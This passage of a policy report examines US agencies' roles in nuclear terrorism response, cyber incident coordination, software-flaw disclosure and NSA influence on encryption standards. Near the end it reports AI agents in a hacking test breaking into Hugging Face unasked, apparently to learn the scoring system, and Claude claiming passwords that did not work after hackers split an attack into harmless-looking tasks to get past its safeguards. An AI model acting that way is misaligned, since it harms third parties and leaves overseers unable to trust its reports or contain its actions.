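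Intelligence agencies have also assessed the threat in advance since at least 1951, when analysts considered whether the Soviet Union could smuggle nuclear weapons into the United States in merchant ships, disguised aircraft or diplomatic shipments. In 1960 they judged such an attack very unlikely unless Soviet leaders had already decided on general war. A 1970 estimate discussed whether China might plant a bomb made to look Soviet, to provoke a crisis or war between its two rivals. These estimates concerned hostile governments, but the government created NEST because of the Boston letter, and the threats NEST handled came mostly from extortionists and hoaxers.

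### Mirage Gold and the exercises before it

Early exercises exposed problems with the first step, judging credibility. The National Security Archive, a private research group that publishes declassified documents, has released participants' comments on one exercise, apparently Mighty Derringer. The assessors issued their first report within an hour, as planned. They then doubted whether to issue the second, due after four hours, because everyone else was already acting as though the threat were real. Some Livermore members of NEST had heard about a possible deployment through an "old boy" network a day or two before the official notice. One participant complained that staff ignored the written emergency procedures.

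NEST also had too few assessors to cover two incident sites at once. Before the exercise, someone had suggested putting them all at one site, with secure communications to the other. The commanders rejected the idea, and support at the second site was inadequate.

Mirage Gold, held in New Orleans in October 1994, was the last in a series of exercises called Mile Shakedown. In the scenario, a fictional terrorist group called the Patriots of National Unity had hidden nuclear devices in the city, and NEST, the FBI, FEMA and the military had to find and disable them. The exercise covered most of the response, including the difficulty of getting scientists, detectives and soldiers to work together.

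The official report on Mirage Gold was positive, but in a January 1995 memo Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official directly responsible for NEST, questioned the integrity and credibility of both the exercise and NEST's leadership. He asked for a full review of the team. His criticism deserves weight because it reflected badly on his own programme. If he was right, the exercise was poor evidence that the team could do its job.

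A review team led by Duane Sewell, a former Livermore official, reported in July 1995 after examining almost every part of NEST, including its management, technical abilities, readiness to deploy, training, exercises, use of intelligence and work with other agencies. The breadth of the review suggests that the department thought the problems went beyond a few mistakes on the day.

Several changes followed, though it is hard to show that Mirage Gold caused them. In June 1995 President Clinton signed a directive that confirmed the FBI's lead in domestic terrorist incidents and made FEMA responsible for coordinating help with the consequences. The nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway and the Oklahoma City bombing, both earlier that year, were probably stronger reasons for the directive. Around the same time, the Energy Department formed the Joint Technical Operations Team, which supports operations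 against nuclear and radiological devices. The team evolved from NEST, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Elite Unit Marks 20 Year Anniversary*. NEST is now the name for all of the NNSA's nuclear emergency work, including guarding major public events and dealing with accidents involving American weapons.

### The military's response forces

If a device went off, the largest military task would be helping survivors. The Department of Defense and the National Guard have built a set of units for this, known as the CBRN Response Enterprise. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In the mid-2010s the units had roughly 18,000 people:

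- 57 Civil Support Teams of 22 full-time Guard members each, who identify the hazard and advise local officials;
- 17 Guard units of about 200 people each, who search for casualties, decontaminate them and give first treatment;
- 10 regional Homeland Response Forces of nearly 600 Guard members each;
- a federal force of about 5,200, with two smaller headquarters units that could take charge of more troops.

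The Civil Support Teams are the main exception to the rule that the military keeps no units whose primary mission is helping civilians. Most of the larger units consist of people who also train for war or have civilian jobs.

This weakness showed in an earlier version of the federal force, which had about 4,700 people when the department began fielding it in 2008. GAO reported the next year that the department had improved the units' training and given the mission a higher priority. But the force had not held a realistic field exercise with all its units, which had to divide their attention between this mission and overseas ones. Some units also rotated through the assignment too quickly to learn to work with one another. GAO warned that the planned response times might be too slow for some incidents. A person trapped near a nuclear explosion could receive a fatal dose of radiation within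 hours, so a force that took two days to arrive could save only some of those who needed help.

The armed forces are clearly active participants in preparing for nuclear terrorism. They have specific duties, units assigned to the work, and a long record of exercises. The intelligence agencies have produced assessments and have a general duty to watch for such plots, but their resources and influence in this field are unknown.

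### The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office

NEST looks for a device after a threat or warning. Customs officers, the Coast Guard, foreign governments and several federal departments all help to stop nuclear material from entering the country without warning. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* explains that by 2005 critics had long complained that the American programmes lacked coordination and central oversight. For example, the State Department had given more than 20 countries radiation monitors that could not detect neutrons, which made them worse at finding plutonium. The Defense and Energy Departments had installed better monitors elsewhere, so some border crossings were easier for smugglers than others.

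In April 2005 President Bush created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) within the Department of Homeland Security. Its job was to design a worldwide system of detectors and inspections, called the global nuclear detection architecture. DNDO ran the domestic part, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State kept control of their own programmes abroad.

DNDO counted 74 federal programmes in the system, with a combined budget of about $2.8 billion in 2007, of which $1.1 billion paid for work overseas. Many of the programmes were older than DNDO. The Department of Defense, for instance, had been helping Russia to secure its nuclear weapons since the early 1990s. DNDO could describe other departments' programmes and point out gaps between them, but it could not order the departments to change them.

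Maurer told the Senate that DNDO's "lack of control over these programs" made it hard to ensure that they worked together. The office had identified several gaps, including small boats, private aircraft and the land border between official crossings. It had begun pilot projects to fill them, and most of these projects depended on other agencies. But three years after its creation it had no overall strategic plan that set out goals, responsibilities and costs. Most people in the office that designed the system were contractors or staff on loan from other agencies. The staff on loan brought useful expertise, but it was lost when they soon returned to their agencies.

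The office did have some influence. Energy Department officials told GAO that DNDO had persuaded them to think beyond fixed detectors at particular sites, and they had begun to help foreign police watch the land between border posts. DNDO, the Defense and Energy Departments and ODNI also agreed to share research findings and coordinate their research plans. That agreement is better evidence that ODNI participated than its listing as a supporting agency in DHS's *Global Nuclear Detection Architecture*, but it does not show that ODNI's advice changed what anyone built or where they put it.

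Progress on the larger task was slow. The law required an annual joint review of the system, but by mid-2010 DNDO had issued only two reports, in June 2008 and January 2010, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In June 2010 GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2010) found that the department had not completed a strategic plan or closed the gaps it had identified. The department issued the plan that December, more than five years after DNDO's creation.

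Comparing NEST's record with DNDO's is unfair because their jobs were very different. NEST had the bounded technical task of disabling a bomb, while DNDO had the open-ended one of watching every route into the country. Their powers also differed. NEST's Nevada office could send its own people and equipment when the FBI needed them, whereas DNDO needed the cooperation of departments that already had their own budgets, priorities and congressional supporters.

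### The successor office and its closure

In December 2017 the Department of Homeland Security announced a new Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office that would also cover chemical and biological threats. A law passed a year later moved all of DNDO's functions, staff, budget authority and assets into it.

The wider remit did not help the nuclear work. The office's acting head later admitted that it had lost its focus on assessing nuclear and radiological risks. He said he was restoring that focus, according to Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture*. Leaders of the House and Senate homeland security committees had also asked the department about reports that it had quietly cut back programmes created after September 2001.

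Congress let the office's long-term authorisation lapse in 2023 and then kept it going through temporary measures. The office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors when the Trump administration moved to close it, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles introduced a bill to preserve the office for another year, but it made no progress. In the department's spending law that spring, Congress instead accepted the administration's proposal to dismantle the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

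The work has moved to other parts of the department. Customs and Border Protection takes over the radiation monitors at ports and border crossings, while FEMA takes over the training, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026). Coyle, who writes a specialist blog on chemical security, thinks both transfers make sense. Customs officers already operate the monitors, so inspections may not suffer much.

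Coyle is more worried about coordination, because a civil-service coordinator has replaced the assistant secretary who used to run the office. DNDO struggled to influence other departments even with its own office and budget, and a coordinator with neither will probably find it harder. In May 2026 the 2018 law still provided for an assistant secretary, and Coyle urged Congress to rewrite it and say what the new arrangement should achieve.

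## Responding to cyberattacks and disclosing software flaws

Intelligence agencies have a larger role in responding to cyberattacks than to outbreaks or nuclear threats. The attackers are often foreign governments that the NSA and CIA already watch. The agencies also break into foreign computers themselves, which gives them an interest they don't have in the other two fields. When they tell a company about a flaw in its software, they help protect its customers but may lose a way of spying. The United States therefore has one set of rules for responding to major attacks and another for deciding which flaws to disclose.

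### Who leads under Directive 41

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called Directive 41, divides the federal response among three lead agencies:

- The FBI leads the "threat response". It investigates, collects evidence, identifies the attacker and looks for ways to disrupt the attack.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads the "asset response", which helps victims to protect their systems and warns others who may be at risk. CISA now does this work.
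- ODNI leads "intelligence support", which includes analysing the threat and finding gaps in what the government knows.

Officials compared a cyberattack to an arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the investigators, according to Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination*. A private company that suffers an attack still manages its own business, legal duties and publicity.

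An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or certain other national interests. For a significant incident, the three lead agencies normally form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which other agencies or companies can join. The group coordinates the response, but each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment.

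The directive's main text does not name the Department of Defense. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives the department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the NSA seats on the group that coordinates policy for major incidents. It makes the defence secretary responsible for the response on the department's networks, and the director of national intelligence for the response on the intelligence agencies' networks. The department joins a coordination group when an attack affects the companies that supply the military.

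The annex required each regular member of the policy group, including these agencies, to be able to carry out its role at any time, to have a plan for incidents too large for its normal staff, and to name a trained senior official to oversee its part. Agencies had 180 days to build the directive into their exercises. These duties applied equally to civilian members such as the Treasury, and the annex did not specify what the military should do if a state government or an electricity company needed its help.

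ODNI had a more specific duty and a dedicated office to carry it out, the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. ODNI's 2025 reorganisation moved that office's core functions elsewhere, so it is unclear what resources ODNI now has for this work.

### The military's role in helping civilians

Three months before the directive, GAO's *Civil Support* (2016) found that the Department of Defense had not settled who would do what if civilian authorities asked for help with a cyberattack. Under its own plan, Northern Command would lead such a mission, but other guidance and some defence officials gave the job to Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks.

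The guidance also left out the dual-status commander, an officer who can command federal troops and National Guard members in the same emergency. Northern Command officials told GAO that a recent cyber exercise had lacked unity of effort because this officer did not control all the responding forces. With these gaps, a governor who needed military specialists to help restore a water system could have lost time while two headquarters worked out which should respond.

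The department agreed to clarify the roles. It issued interim policy in June 2017 and added cyber incidents to its standing order for civil support in 2019. It also drafted an instruction on the dual-status commander. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although that instruction was still a draft.

A less favourable GAO audit, *DOD Needs to Address Cyber Incident Training Requirements* (2017), found that the Defense Department had submitted a collection of existing documents instead of the comprehensive plan Congress required for Cyber Command to support civilian authorities. The documents fully covered two of the six subjects that the law required, partly covered three, and left out training.

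In 2015, Cyber Command's Cyber Guard exercise tested how the department would respond to a major attack on American critical infrastructure, and the Army National Guard trained its network-defence teams in a civil-support scenario. Northern Command used a third exercise, Vista Host II, to examine its planning assumptions and the resources it might need. GAO still wanted a larger exercise that included more of the organisations involved.

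Military leaders had reason to keep the commitment limited. Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led Cyber Command and the NSA, said that the Defense Department was "not resourced or tasked to defend every single computer in the U.S.", according to Nextgov's *How should the Pentagon confront civil cyber emergencies?* (2016). He named the Department of Homeland Security as responsible for helping the private sector. On the five markers, the military had rehearsed and, from 2017, had a clearer duty. These audits do not show that it had staff set aside for civilian victims or that it influenced the civilian response, so on this evidence its participation was nominal.

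### The SolarWinds response

The SolarWinds intrusion tested Directive 41 against a very capable attacker. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The hackers hid a backdoor in a genuine version of Orion, and from early 2020 they used it to enter the networks of federal agencies and companies.

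FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. On 13 December CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off affected Orion systems. Three days later the government announced a coordination group made up of the FBI, CISA and ODNI, with support from the NSA.

The FBI sent specialists to collect evidence. CISA issued instructions and released a software tool for finding suspicious activity. ODNI sent daily reports to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and held weekly calls with the intelligence agencies. The NSA helped work out how far the intrusion had spread and gave technical advice to the other agencies, the military and defence companies. The Department of Defense dealt with its own networks and, unlike the civilian agencies, did not have to report to CISA.

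Much of the evidence was already gone because the hackers had been inside for months, while some agencies kept activity logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Of the 23 major civilian agencies that reported to CISA, five had seen unusual activity, and six could not produce enough records to work out what had happened in their cloud systems. Intelligence about foreign hackers cannot make up for missing records like these.

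Secrecy also slowed the response. An ODNI official told GAO that sharing information between law enforcement, companies and intelligence agencies was difficult and slow, partly because they worked at different levels of classification. Staff passed information by hand, and officials wanted a shared channel other than email. This is a drawback of involving intelligence agencies, because companies can make little use of warnings their staff are not allowed to read.

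In March 2021 the government set up a second group after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. About ten private companies took part in that response. Three officials from the agencies involved told GAO that working with companies had made their response more efficient. The White House wound down both groups on 19 April. Its *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) cited a large increase in patching and a fall in the number of victims. In June, CISA was still helping agencies remove the SolarWinds hackers.

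ODNI and the NSA were both active participants by the five markers. They had assigned tasks and dedicated staff, and they produced reports or technical guidance. There is also good evidence that they had influence, because the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and announced sanctions on Russia on 15 April 2021. Private investigators contributed to the technical case, but intelligence agencies were probably essential to naming the particular service. The agencies were much less useful for early detection, since a company gave the first public warning.

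### How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works

When a federal agency finds a software flaw that the maker does not know about, it can report the flaw or use it for spying. Specialists call such a flaw a "zero-day", because the maker has had no days to fix it. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the interests different agencies have in the decision.

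The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. Technology experts had been demanding more openness, especially after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency that finds or acquires a flaw checks whether it is newly discovered and not publicly known. If so, the agency sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
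2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their interests and whether they agree with the recommendation.
3. If they disagree, their specialists try to settle the matter. If that fails, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.
4. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that objects to the result can take the case to the National Security Council.
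5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public.

The board has ten members: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Department of Defense. A White House official directs the process.

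The board first judges how dangerous the flaw is by asking how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the same flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs this danger against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and criminal investigations, and asks whether the agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers how American companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw.

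The NSA runs the secretariat, but it is also the government's main hacking agency, so it gains more than most from secrecy. The secretariat cannot decide a case by itself, but it keeps the records and organises the discussions. The NSA also protects government networks, which gives it a reason to want flaws fixed. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, point out that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some of the most dangerous flaws. They also argue that the process now needs to change.

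Some flaws never reach the board because, under the charter, agreements with foreign governments or companies can restrict disclosure. For example, a contractor might sell an agency a hacking tool on condition that the agency keeps the underlying flaw secret. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes such exclusions as loopholes. An agency can therefore follow the process and still keep a dangerous flaw from the departments that would argue for fixing it.

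### What the disclosure counts show

In 2015, before the charter, the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It said makers had fixed some of the rest before it could tell them, and that it had kept others secret for national security reasons. The figure didn't reflect how serious the flaws were or how long the NSA had used them before disclosure. An agency could disclose 91 minor flaws, keep the nine most useful and still report the same percentage.

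A later law requires ODNI to report on the process to Congress every year, including how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they disclosed. The U.S. Code makes the main report classified, but Senator Ron Wyden released the first public figures in early 2025. In the year to September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that agencies had reconsidered.

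The 10 older cases suggest that the yearly reviews sometimes lead to disclosure, and that in about a quarter of the cases the government had known about the flaw since at least the previous year. The public figures leave out how many flaws agencies submitted or kept, so nobody outside government can calculate what share they disclosed. ODNI also reported that the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers have fixed. This omission is significant because disclosure protects people only if a fix follows.

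Healey and his students estimated that the government was keeping between two dozen and 225 software flaws secret, according to The Intercept (2017), whereas many critics had suspected thousands. Daniel had also said that people overestimated the government's efforts to collect flaws. Healey's estimate is now ten years old and predates AI systems that can find many flaws quickly.

### EternalBlue and the case against secrecy

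The main criticism of the process concerns EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. After the agency learned that someone might have stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue the following month.

On 12 May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers and locked their files for ransom. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue and other tools in NotPetya, a destructive program that the White House later said had caused billions of dollars in damage. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites the two attacks as evidence that buying, using and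 storing software flaws is risky, but acknowledges that many governments consider them indispensable for intelligence.

American officials replied that the people who had turned the tool into a weapon were responsible. Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that the NSA had not built it to hold data for ransom. Microsoft had released its fix almost two months before WannaCry, and many victims had not installed it. In a statement that Sauter (2017) published with the charter in *Document*, the White House made the broader argument that agencies use software flaws to identify attackers, collect evidence and respond to hostile governments.

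The argument about intelligence is reasonable, and the SolarWinds sanctions show why a government wants to know who attacked it. The argument about late patching is weaker, because far more computers would probably have had the fix by 2017 if the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier. The NSA also had to keep the tool secure for as long as it kept the flaw secret, and it failed. It is harder to say whether the intelligence was worth the damage, because the public cannot see what the NSA learned.

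By the five markers, the NSA clearly takes an active part in decisions about software flaws. But the markers measure how much an agency does, and an active agency may still put its own mission ahead of public safety.

### Flaws that AI systems find

AI may change how agencies decide whether to disclose software flaws. Companies disclosed 10,740 flaws in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January, according to Google research described in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the flaws that Google's researchers thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of the others. Part of the difference probably comes from researchers using AI to search the most sensitive software.

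Attacks have not risen as much as discoveries of software flaws. Google's researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The US government's catalogue showed no increase by late July, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). But attackers can move quickly when they find a flaw useful. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group exploited it within four days of its public disclosure.

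The Equities Review Board was designed to handle few enough flaws that officials could discuss each one. If the NSA used AI to find hundreds at once, the board would need to sort them automatically or give many of them little scrutiny. Keeping a flaw secret would also become riskier, because a foreign government with a similar model could find it too. Both points favour faster disclosure, although companies would then have more fixes to write and their customers more to install. A new federal clearinghouse is meant to help manage that work, but Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts think the government has promised too much.

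The process covers only software flaws that government agencies find or acquire. When Anthropic or Google uses its own model to find a flaw, the company decides whom to tell.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected hackers using its coding tool to break into other organisations. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November and said with high confidence that the hackers were a group working for the Chinese state. They had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work.

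The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attack was deliberate misuse, but it was espionage and fell far short of mass harm.

Anthropic said that over the next ten days, while it worked out the scale of the operation, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and "coordinated with authorities". It did not name those authorities or describe what they did. Under Directive 41, the FBI would normally lead the investigation, CISA would help victims, and ODNI would coordinate intelligence on the Chinese group. The announcement is evidence that Anthropic contacted some part of government before going public, but what these agencies produced, and whether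 they changed the outcome, is unknown.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, was a loss of control rather than misuse. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking ability, although nobody had told them to attack the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

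Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. The Business Times reports that OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

Directive 41 can cover such an event, because its definition of a cyber incident does not require a human attacker or intent to cause harm. The asset response would be much the same as for an ordinary attack, but the threat response would be less familiar. The FBI leads the threat response partly because a foreign government may be involved, and investigators could not easily have ruled that out before 20 July. Once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, foreign intelligence was of little further use, and the most useful evidence was in the company's records.

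The agencies' contribution to the response is unknown, because the dates do not show whether either company called the FBI or CISA before its announcement, or whether the NSA or ODNI took part afterwards. Congress's reaction is better documented. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September.

Directive 41 would not have required either company to report the intrusion. It only directs the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to publish contact details for victims who want to report an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article on the national security law website Lawfare, argued for better information-sharing requirements after an incident during a developer's internal test, probably this one. A reporting requirement would have to cover the developer as well as the victim, since Hugging Face could describe the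 damage but only OpenAI could see what its agents had been doing.

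## The NSA and civilian encryption standards

The NSA has much the same conflict of interest over encryption as over software flaws, because strong encryption protects the government's messages but also makes other people's harder to read. Civilian encryption standards, which are instructions for scrambling data, come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Once NIST adopts a standard, banks, software companies and foreign users often adopt it too.

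The NSA has helped develop several civilian encryption standards. In the 1970s it pushed for a shorter key in the first, the Data Encryption Standard, while helping to strengthen the rest of the design. About thirty years later it very probably put a secret weakness into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption keys.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for an encryption method that could protect the government's unclassified data. It received few responses, so it asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a design descended from Lucifer, a system it had supplied for a British bank's cash machines. The Bureau asked the NSA to judge the candidates, and the two agencies chose IBM's.

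According to its declassified history, the NSA was divided over whether to help with a public encryption standard. A good standard might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting telephone calls by the US government and defence companies on a large scale, which was a reason for better protection at home. The agency decided to help, then looked for ways to limit the damage to its own spying. Its staff discussed a standard that only a very expensive machine trying every possible key could break.

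A key is a secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages. Each additional bit (binary digit) doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The NSA wanted IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 1/256 as many as IBM's 64 bits would have allowed.

At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought that a machine to search all the keys of the proposed Data Encryption Standard (DES) would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and need at least six months to complete a search. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish the search in a day. The National Bureau of Standards adopted DES in 1977 anyway. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

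The NSA also affected the "S-boxes" in DES, eight small tables that each replace six bits with four. DES passes a message through these tables sixteen times. Without them, an attacker could easily solve for the key using simple algebra. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the tables, because IBM would not explain all the reasons for their design. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it to keep some of the test findings private.

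Coppersmith (1994), one of IBM's designers, gave the explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the team had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, which academic researchers worked out only around 1990. In this method, the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Comparing the two messages in a pair cancels out much of the key's effect. If a table tends to turn one particular difference into another, the attacker can follow that pattern through the rounds and work back to the key.

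IBM's designers chose tables in which any such pattern would hold at most a quarter of the time. An attacker needs the pattern to survive many tables in a row, which is very unlikely. The best published attack of this kind as of 1994 needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. He said IBM had kept the design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful way of attacking other codes.

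The NSA's share of the credit for the tables is less clear. Coppersmith credits IBM's team and says that the NSA gave technical advice. The agency's history says it worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found only that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with them. The safest reading is that IBM designed the tables with the NSA's help.

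The committee also cleared the NSA of tampering and said that IBM had made all the important decisions. Its only finding on the key was that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", which was accurate but left out the agency's reason for wanting a shorter key. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years.

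DES lasted much longer than that. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Richard George, who helped evaluate DES for the NSA, as saying that his colleagues made no provision for lengthening the key because they never expected the standard to survive so long. In 1987 the NSA proposed a more sophisticated replacement, but banks had already spent heavily on DES and asked to keep it. NIST did not adopt a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, until 2001.

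By the five markers, the NSA was an active participant in DES. Its scientists moved back and forth between the two agencies, it produced the government's technical evaluation, and it changed the key length.

### The Computer Security Act of 1987

The NSA's authority over civilian systems remained in dispute for the next decade. In the late 1970s President Carter left codes for national security information with the NSA and made the Commerce Department responsible for protecting other sensitive information. The Reagan administration reversed much of this in 1984 with a directive that put the NSA's director in charge of security for all US information systems. An NSA memo quoted on the privacy group EPIC's page *Computer Security Act of 1987* says that the NSA "engineered" the directive and that it removed the National Bureau of Standards from this work.

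Congress gave the lead back to the Bureau in the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988. The Act made the Bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive but unclassified information on federal computers. Classified and military systems stayed outside its authority. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate" and to use the NSA's security guidelines only as far as the Bureau judged them suitable. The NSA received at least one seat on a new thirteen-member advisory board. Federal agencies had to send their computer security plans to both the Bureau and the NSA for comment.

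The Act gave the NSA an almost nominal role, but in practice the agency had far more influence. It employed many more cryptographers than NIST, and NIST needed their help. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum that created a joint working group with equal numbers from each, and critics complained that the memorandum gave the NSA more say than Congress had intended.

Two years later NIST proposed an NSA-designed standard for digital signatures. Outside cryptographers objected that its keys were too short, and NIST allowed longer ones before adopting the standard in 1994. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 kept NIST in charge of civilian standards and again required it to consult other agencies, including the NSA.

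### How Dual_EC_DRBG could be predicted

Encryption software needs random numbers, mainly to make secret keys. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so it uses a program called a pseudorandom number generator to produce many more numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number, its "state". For each request, it calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, and so any keys made from them.

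Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, does this with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. This is a kind of curve whose points mathematicians can add together to get another point on the curve. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly even for enormous numbers, but there is no known practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. If the current state is *s*, then

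- the output is the horizontal coordinate of *s*Q, with the first 16 bits removed;
- the next state is the horizontal coordinate of *s*P.

This is secure if P and Q have no known connection. But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* and set P = *d*Q. That person could take an output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the next state. Secure websites send some random numbers unencrypted at the start of each connection, so an eavesdropper who knew *d* could use those to work out the secret ones that follow.

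Nobody can work out *d*, the key to the back door, from P and Q alone, so outsiders could show that a back door was possible but not that anyone held the key.

### Warnings, and NIST's response to them

As early as October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in effect the public half of a random secret key. He wrote that there was a safer way to generate it, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reproduce the exchange in *Dual EC*. They are severe critics of the NSA, but the emails support their account well.

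By January 2005 two researchers at Certicom, a cryptography company, had discovered how the back door could work. Kelsey later said that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft had reported the problem to an American standards committee that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted equipment already using them to qualify for government certification. In 2006 academics showed that Dual EC's outputs were not properly random. It was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

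NIST nevertheless included Dual EC among the four generators in a standard it issued in June 2006. An appendix explained how users could create their own points, which would have shut out anyone who knew *d*, but recommended against it. Products that used other points could not receive the certification that many government buyers required.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the problem widely known at a cryptography conference in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* described a test in which they replaced Q with a point whose secret they knew. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and suggested that each user generate a random Q. That November, *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier,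 advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard.

Most cryptographers then assumed that Dual EC would not be used. In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Dozens of commercial products also turned out to include Dual EC, and it was the default generator in a widely used software library from RSA Security. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator in its products.

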